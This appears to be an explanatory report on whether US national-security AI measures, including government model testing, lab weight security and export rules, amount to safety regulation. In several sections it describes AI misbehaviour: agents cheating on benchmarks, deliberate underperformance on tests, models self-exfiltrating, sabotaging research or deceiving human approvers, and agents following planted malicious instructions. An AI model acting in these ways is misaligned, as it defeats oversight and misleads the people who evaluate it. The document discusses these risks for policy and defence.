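# Whether national-security AI measures amount to safety regulation under another name

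## The claim, the reply and how to compare them

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes binding duties on developers to prevent serious harm from their models, whoever or whatever causes it. A national-security measure is a government action that officials justify by citing a threat from a foreign state or other hostile actor. Since January 2025 the United States government has dropped "AI safety" as a policy goal. But in the name of national security, it has tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, pressed AI companies to guard their systems against theft, and controlled the export of advanced chips. In June 2026 it issued an export order that led Anthropic, a leading developer, to take two models off the market. People in Washington now argue over whether these measures amount to safety regulation under another name.

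Whether national-security measures amount to safety regulation depends largely on which danger one has in mind. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a bad purpose, such as a criminal who has it attack a hospital's network. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it can occur without anyone meaning harm. A model that learned in training to score well by hiding its mistakes would go on hiding them, even from an honest user in a well-guarded building. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, and misalignment is the route to it that safety researchers fear most. Security agencies have long experience with misuse because it involves a person they can find and deter, whereas misalignment involves no such person.

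A precautionary rule restricts an activity, or makes the developer show that it is safe, before anyone has demonstrated harm. For example, an American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence. After-the-fact enforcement leaves the company free to sell and lets courts, prosecutors or agencies act once something has gone wrong. Most American software has developed under this kind of enforcement, which is why proposals to require permission to release a model provoke such strong feelings.

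### The advocates' demands and Executive Order 14110

The most complete early list of demands is the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, wanted governments to license the most powerful systems and to audit a developer's safety and security plans before any large training run. Developers would need approval before deployment, as drug makers do, and would have to provide evidence that the system posed no undue risk and that its benefits outweighed its harms. The institute also wanted monitoring after release, tight limits on open publication of the strongest systems, and a pause in developing systems far beyond the best models of the day. Its brief *Policymaking In The Pause* added third-party audits and measures against leaks of model weights, the numbers a model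 learns in training (anyone who copies them has the model).

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) went further. It rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient and proposed a global cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, along with "affirmative" evaluations to keep risk below an acceptable level. The duty to report safety incidents is best known from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

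Some advocates at first held back from asking for stronger rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company feared that a law drafted before the risks were clear would create paperwork and miss the real dangers. So the company settled for supporting transparency rules and chip controls. Amodei now asks for mandatory third-party testing, including for loss of control, and for a government power to block a release.

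President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 gave the advocates part of what they wanted. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines "dual-use foundation models" as large, broadly applicable models that perform, or could easily be made to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, and the last of these dangers involves no foreign adversary.

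Companies that developed such models, or intended to, had to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria, the duty covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and total computing power. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing for flaws). Until official guidance was issued, these included the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to replicate itself.

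| What advocates asked for | What Executive Order 14110 did |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required companies to report test results, with no pass mark |
| Reporting of large training runs | Adopted, including runs still at the planning stage |
| Secured weights | Required a description of the protections, with no minimum standard |
| Incident reports | Absent from the reporting duties |
| Licensing | Absent |
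| Power to halt a release | Absent |

A company could therefore train a dangerous model, send the government a truthful account of it and release it the next day. Even this reporting requirement ended when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's order had also called for checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, under a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015. Trump told Congress that March that he had revoked the order but that the emergency remained in effect.

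### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that institutions and powers matter more than the reason officials give for them. A government that wants to keep terrorists from using a model to make a pathogen needs access to the model before release, people who can test it, information about how the developer guards the weights, and some way to block its release. A government worried about a model escaping human control needs the same access and powers, and much of the same staff. This capacity takes years to build, but a memorandum might be enough to change its purpose. A company waiting for approval also waits just as long whatever the official reason.

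Opponents of regulation complained early on that a defense production law was being used to regulate AI under another name. The reporting duties in Biden's AI order rested on the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national-security law. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warned of a "back-door regulatory regime for AI," in remarks reproduced in the institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*.

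He repeated the warning to a House subcommittee in March 2024. The record of that hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), contains the opponents' case in some detail. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired it, asked what safety reports had to do with defense production. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that the act exists to cure shortages and America had no shortage of AI. He saw "no limiting principle" that would stop a later president from using it on other technologies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute saw a turn toward a "permissioned or precautionary approach" and predicted that agencies would not give the power back. She also said developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, which overstates the order, since it asked for red-teaming results. Reporting duties that forbid nothing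 and demand no proof of safety are hardly precautionary in the strict sense, but she feared where they would lead. In October 2024 Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) made the same complaint against the Commerce Department's proposed rule for carrying out the duties.

Safety advocates saw the same overlap and welcomed it. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post written around the change of government in 2024, predicted that national security would dominate any AI regulation for the next four years. It advised readers to "lean into" the common ground, such as monitoring the chip supply chain, better cybersecurity at AI companies and restrictions related to weapons. Leicht opposed this strategy but explained its political logic in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025. He wrote that Republicans had little interest in regulating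 a commercial technology but might have more in making a strategic capability safe and reliable.

A December 2024 bill shows how far this could go. Five senators, including Republicans, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill would have imposed red-teaming and cybersecurity standards on developers and prohibited the deployment of risky models, a power that Biden's order never contained. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* welcomed it as the first federal bill for robust oversight of frontier systems. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it the first comprehensive legislation on AI's existential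 risks. Yet the senators' list of threats included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, but not loss of control. The advocates were applauding the powers and, presumably, expecting the list to grow. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

The later history of the Defense Production Act supports the claim, though the claim's supporters may not welcome the example. Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic or to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Cato Institute reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI observed that a statute designed for steel mills and tank factories fits such a dispute awkwardly. Still, one administration had used the act to collect safety reports, and the next threatened to use it to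 remove a developer's safeguards. If such powers outlast their original purpose, safety advocates cannot be sure that the next use will serve safety.

This is awkward for conservatives who dislike regulation but believe that AI will transform the world. Dean Ball, an analyst who was the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, is the clearest example. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at upwards of 80 percent, perhaps 90. He thought a model was unlikely to go rogue and that most regulation was premature, because early rules might lock in a bad arrangement before anyone understood the technology. But he had no faith in liability alone either, joking that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic would mean suing Al-Qaeda. After the 2024 election, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that he hoped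 Republicans would hire good technical people to study the major risks and avoid strict regulation.

By June 2026 Ball was describing a "de facto licensing regime", in which developers need government consent to release a model although no law requires it. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* he admitted that he could not pretend to be mad about it, since a sufficiently powerful model affects the sovereignty of the state. Anyone who expects superintelligence must also expect the state to take an interest, and those who reject civilian rules may instead get control by security officials, with fewer procedures. Ball proposes that Congress pass a statute restraining both industry and government.

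### The reply

Those who reject the claim can accept that the tools look alike and still argue, first, that national-security measures have more legitimacy. Even people who want a very small state think it should defend against foreign enemies, so a measure with that aim starts with a level of consent that a general power to license software lacks.

Security and safety measures also differ in scope. A measure against adversaries is supposed to apply only to them, but Biden's order covered discrimination, workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy as well as weapons, and Chilson counted 136 separate deliverables in it. The aims of security and safety can even conflict. Mace's biggest security concern about AI was losing the lead to China. An official who shares that fear wants American models to arrive sooner, while a safety regulator may accept a delay.

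Both sides can cite Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 to set up voluntary testing of models with strong cyber capabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) called it a safety order in the headline and quoted a clause that denies any intent to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found some tasks in Trump's order similar to those in Biden's, but also saw a continuing shift from safety, meaning aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats.

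The reply is weakest where it relies on limits that exist on paper. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, wrote after the June 2026 export order that government, no longer companies, will determine which models are too dangerous, and that without legislation it can do so only through "ad hoc legal contortions". A person can also accept the whole reply and find it bad news, on the view that security measures differ from safety regulation mainly in being less effective at keeping AI safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military adoption of AI weakens the thresholds for acceptable risk, and that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. Leicht worried about secrecy, which lets officials dismiss outside experts, and about an arms race in which everybody cuts corners.

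### Five questions

Five questions are more useful than labels for deciding whether a national-security AI measure is safety regulation. Labels are not enough because Biden's order had "safe" in its title but relied on a defense statute. That order is also a convenient case for trying out the questions.

1. **What danger triggers the measure?** It may be a hostile actor, a capability, or the model's own conduct. Biden's order used capability, and so covered evasion of human control no matter who was at the keyboard. A capability trigger can also catch misalignment by accident: a model able to break into networks for a criminal is able to do it for reasons of its own.

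2. **Whom does it bind?** The reporting duties applied to every developer above the computing threshold. Other measures bind a single company, or foreign buyers, or only those who volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

3. **Who decides, under what law, and can anyone challenge the decision?** Here Ball's comparison with the FDA is useful. The agency may reject a drug only on grounds that Congress has listed, must explain itself in writing, and faces appeals that can end in court. Biden's order had a named department and a named statute, though twenty state attorneys general denied that the statute stretched so far. Of the system that had emerged by late June 2026, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, the administration included, knew the requirements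 for approval.

4. **Who must prove what before release?** The Future of Life Institute put the burden on the developer. Biden's order put it on nobody. Amodei's proposal lies in between, with compulsory tests by a third party and a government that may block the model if the results show unacceptable risk.

5. **Does the measure reach work inside the lab?** An adversary usually needs a released model or a stolen one. A misaligned model could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere while the developer's own staff are its only users, and a rule that begins at release would come too late. The reporting duties of 2023 did reach inside, since they covered planned training runs, but they gave the government information and no power to intervene.

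## Government model testing: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The body that tests frontier models for the United States government has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) traces that change in terminology at NASA. The testing body has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and cannot forbid a product. Because the same office worked first for safety and then for national security, its record is a good test of how much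 the official purpose matters.

### From "safety" to "standards"

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, within days of Executive Order 14110. The institute made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure capabilities and safety risks and reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement described no obligation for either company to delay a release or act on a finding.

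Even then, much of the work was about security. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in experts from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies. The institute's main draft guidance for developers concerned misuse. Late that year, it worked with the British institute to test new Anthropic and OpenAI models. The tests covered biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and only the last was not an obvious security concern.

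Vice President JD Vance showed the change of mood at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Four months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and said it would evaluate capabilities and identify vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. Lutnick gave the institute its national-security remit, but in the same statement, which CIO Dive reported, he also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

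People disagreed immediately about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that July, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Carvao was more accurate about the purpose of the tests, but MacKenzie was more accurate about the organization itself, since slides from NIST (2025) show that the center stayed where it was and remained industry's main contact for testing.

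The White House set CAISI's new tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, working with their developers and with agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to look for backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a secret trigger) and other vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems, and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

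Two of the plan's tasks address problems that can arise without an adversary. One was to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a program on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and on methods of controlling AI systems. The other was incident response, which the plan justified as a way to limit damage to critical services "if systems fail" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Systems can fail without being attacked, so a little of the old safety agenda survived in the plan, even though it avoided the word "safety".

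### How an evaluation runs

CAISI has no power to demand an unreleased model, so it needs an agreement before it can evaluate one. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models still unreleased. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

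The developer then provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped. Users regularly find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the refusals), and someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. Testers therefore want to know the most the model could do for someone who has defeated its safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

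Many of the tasks are automated benchmarks, sets of problems with answers that a computer can check. In cybersecurity, a typical problem is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. For long tasks, the testers wrap the model in software that lets it run commands, and they limit the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on tests of this kind. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* did the same for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

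Testers must also check how the model got its answers. A model may have seen the problems in training, so evaluators value unpublished problem sets. An agent can also cheat, for instance by finding the solution online, and then its score overstates its skill. The center's research blog has a post on this. Such cheating is a sign of what a model tends to do when no one has told it to break the rules, but testers who want to measure skill need to remove it.

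A score means little alone, so the testers compare it with a baseline. This is usually the scores of other models that did the same tasks under the same budget, or of people working without the model. Under the agreements, the results inform the government and may lead the developer to make voluntary improvements. Few results become public. NIST's list of the center's news contains far fewer than 40 evaluations, and several of those are of Chinese models. The developers of those models had released the weights for anyone to download, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no trade secrets to protect.

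### DeepSeek V4 Pro

A good example is the center's April 2026 test of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the design in unusual detail. The testers ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to rule out a faulty setup. They then used nine benchmarks in five fields, a set they had committed to in advance so that they could not pick tests by their results. Agents had a budget of one million weighted tokens on the hacking and code-porting tasks and 500,000 on a third benchmark.

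| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
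| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Combined rating | All five fields | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The three remaining benchmarks were mathematics contests, on which all four models scored 90 percent or more.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

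p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it, and that chance approaches certainty as ability exceeds difficulty by a wider margin. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally. It then puts ability on a scale where 200 more points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are roughly thirteen times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

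The center concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and performed much like GPT-5, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only two months old. It was also cheap. Across seven benchmarks, it cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability.

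Because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, the eight-month figure is more credible than a company's selection of its own best results. Still, most of V4 Pro's deficit comes from three benchmarks, two of which CAISI built. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because it is not public. The hacking score, which is the most relevant to national security, is an estimate from a sample of the 285 exercises. All of these results measure how capable the model is. They show how far China is behind, which matters to an official deciding on chip exports, but not whether V4 Pro would help a terrorist make a pathogen or disobey its user.

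### What changed with the name

The present center does much the same work on American models as the 2024 institute did. It gets access before release through voluntary agreements, tests for dangerous capabilities, and passes on findings that a company is free to ignore. It has kept the taskforce and has agreements with more developers. It also still cooperates with Britain, and NIST's news list includes a joint evaluation with the British institute from summer 2026.

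But the center has no mandate to pursue safety as a goal, and its list of dangers is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not listed. The center could still study it, because the list only gives examples, but the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to study a danger before a model has shown it, which is when safety researchers most want to look.

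The center has also taken on work outside a safety regulator's role. It must assess the state of international competition, represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and help secure American dominance of international standards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the old institute helped launch in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It still publishes advice on testing models.

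The center is small for all these duties. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The center hired a director in April 2026, and he was fired within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. The same report says that the center no longer publishes its research and that Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. The claim that it no longer publishes is too broad, since NIST later listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and the center issued guidance in October and November. The complaint is fairer if it refers to safety findings about American models, the ones most Americans use.

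The center's independence is in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps funding. Both could be right. A test result delivered inside the White House is more likely to affect a model's release, but the public is less likely to see it.

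### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations test what a model can do when directed, while propensity evaluations test what it tends to do without being told to. In a propensity evaluation, a tester might give a model an ordinary office task, leave a password where the model can find it, and see whether it uses the password to get past a restriction. Misalignment concerns what a model tends to do, so a government that tests only capabilities cannot detect it directly.

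As far as is publicly known, CAISI has tested American models only for capabilities, but it has gone further with Chinese ones. Its 2025 study of DeepSeek's models, published by NIST as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security flaws and censorship as well as performance. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The second result measures propensity, since the testers had not told the models to take the party's side. The center's remit also includes hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. CAISI can therefore study a model's tendencies when it suspects that a foreign government put them there, but it has no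 instruction to do the same for an American model whose developer meant well.

The center's guidance has gone further than its tests. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing advice for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's means of oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so actions that result from a hacker's hostile prompt or a planted backdoor do not count.

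That is close to a definition of misalignment in action, and the country's electronic spy agency co-wrote it. It also covers incidents during training, long before release. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people that May, also covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions, as well as attacks. This is good evidence that security institutions can take up safety work without any change in their legal purpose. But the October practices are voluntary. They help a company contain an agent and respond when it misbehaves, but do not show the government which models are likely to misbehave.

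### Britain's institute and the limits of a hacking test

Britain made a similar name change on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. But it kept working on misalignment. Later that year it launched a fund for alignment research, and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes alignment tests that the institute ran on the model before release. A government can evidently still test a model's propensities under the name of security, if it has the staff and the will to do so.

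A capability test cannot separate security concerns from safety concerns, because the same result can matter to both. Suppose testers switch off a model's safeguards and direct it to break into a simulated, undefended company network, and it succeeds in every run. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, but the result would still matter to a security service worried about stolen weights and jailbreaks. It would matter equally to a safety researcher asking whether company defenses could hold a model that tried to escape its developer's control. Results from the NSA's classified benchmark of cyber capabilities would also matter to both, though officials use it for a different purpose.

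Yet in such a test the model attacks because the testers told it to, so its success is not evidence that it would break into a network when asked to do something else. Removing safeguards is the right way to find the limit of a model's ability, but it also changes the behavior that a propensity test would need to measure. A tester interested in misalignment would therefore want the model in the form its developer intends to use.

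While models were weak, capability tests could stand in for propensity tests. If a model cannot break into a hardened network, testers don't need to know whether it would try to. This reasoning applies to both misuse and misalignment, so a government program aimed at hackers was also useful to people who worried about misalignment but not about hackers or China. The reasoning fails once a model succeeds in every run, and any remaining reassurance about misalignment then has to come from the model's tendencies or the controls around it. Capability tests also assume that the model is trying. A model that deliberately did badly would look safe, so even testers who care only about capabilities must eventually consider propensity.

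### Export law and foreign biologists

Biology is harder to test than hacking because testers can simulate a computer network but have no safe way to simulate a pathogen laboratory. They depend on a small number of specialists to judge whether a model's advice would work. Many of these specialists are not American, so national-security law may hinder the testing.

The argument is that American export rules can weaken biosecurity tests of AI models. The rules cover listed pathogens and toxins and the technology for developing or producing them. Showing such technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. Published information is exempt, but a good biosecurity test has to go beyond it, because most amateurs fail for lack of the practical know-how that papers leave out. A developer that shares its test questions with a British virologist, or lets her read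 the answers of a model without safeguards, may therefore need an export license. Because civil penalties do not depend on bad intent, a cautious company lawyer will advise leaving foreigners out or asking easier questions.

How serious this is depends on how much of the material is unpublished and controlled, which companies and officials may not know until they have looked at the answers. Many questions will be harmless, and the Commerce Department could issue licenses or write an exemption for approved evaluators. Without an exemption, the rule restricts the most informative tests most. It was written to keep foreigners from learning controlled information from Americans, so it is poorly suited to cases where an American company needs foreigners to assess how dangerous its model is.

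## Lab security: protecting model weights from theft

Lab security means protecting an AI company's model weights, secrets and computers from theft or sabotage. Government testers switch off a model's safeguards partly because someone who stole the model could do the same, and effective lab security would prevent that theft.

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. In a report on securing weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also spread an unrestricted copy widely. Theft therefore worries both officials who fear losing a lead over China and people who care only about what terrorists might do with an unrestricted model.

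A rival may not need a model's weights. It can ask the model many questions and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. It can also steal research methods, which are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods, whereas nobody can memorize terabytes of weights.

### RAND's five security levels

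Most discussion of lab security uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report. RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods somewhere. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

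RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the type of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, logs of every sensitive interaction |
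| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, a program against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

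The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels (SLs) but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is still out of reach for AI labs. Unless something changes, they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, describes a hypothetical attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of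 up to $1 billion.

### Company commitments

Companies first promised to protect weights as a safety measure. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) put theft and a model's escape during internal use under the same heading, "containment". Google DeepMind (2025) justified its security levels by arguing that anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the frontier-model evaluation group METR, lists weight security among the elements that twelve companies' policies share. On weight security, at least, national-security officials took up something that safety advocates and developers were already asking for.

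Security commitments have not kept pace with model capabilities. Anthropic used to promise security against state-level thieves, roughly SL4, once its models became capable enough. Since February 2026 it has only recommended that level for the industry as a whole. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the company's existing protections and promises ambitious security research, but says that one company cannot commit to the rest alone. It argues that if Anthropic stopped to build defenses while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real but add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Their point is hard to dispute, since a binding rule is the standard remedy when every developer needs a security standard and none will adopt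 it alone.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the attackers RAND had placed at SL3. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company's previous framework reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

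The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model might have reached Critical for cyber capabilities and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

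The labs' actual security is harder to establish than their promises, because publishing the details would help attackers. In 2025 *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at about SL3. That may be too high, since in April 2026 unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. If the SL3 estimate is right, the labs can stop criminals and disgruntled employees but cannot reliably stop foreign intelligence services, which are the main concern of the national-security argument.

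### Defenses that also contain a model

A misaligned model might copy itself out of the lab, which researchers call self-exfiltration, or stay and sabotage the work there. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and believe that the defenses against it "substantially overlap" with those against foreign states. Their draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, so protection against it depends largely on how well the ordinary security measures work for that purpose.

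At SL3, staff work with the weights only through restricted software, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The draft SL5 standard confines the weights to "enclaves" where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. An AI agent doing an engineer's job has only the permissions it receives, and it cannot give the second person's approval itself, though it might deceive that person into giving it. Outside the enclaves, the standard lets models write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review, because automated research is the main reason to build such a facility. A bad experiment there cannot easily reach the weights, but it can still corrupt the research.

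Logging also helps against both human insiders and AI systems. Once its models can automate much of AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Weight theft is likely to be easier to spot than sabotage by a model, because moving such a large file leaves a fairly clear trace, while sabotage may look like an ordinary bug. An AI reviewer could also share the faults of the model it is checking.

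Vetting staff does almost nothing to contain a model. The draft standard sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modeled on the government's security clearance form, and the company also interviews employees at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. A model has no finances to examine or former colleagues to interview. The nearest equivalent to a background check for a model is a propensity evaluation, which RAND's levels do not include.

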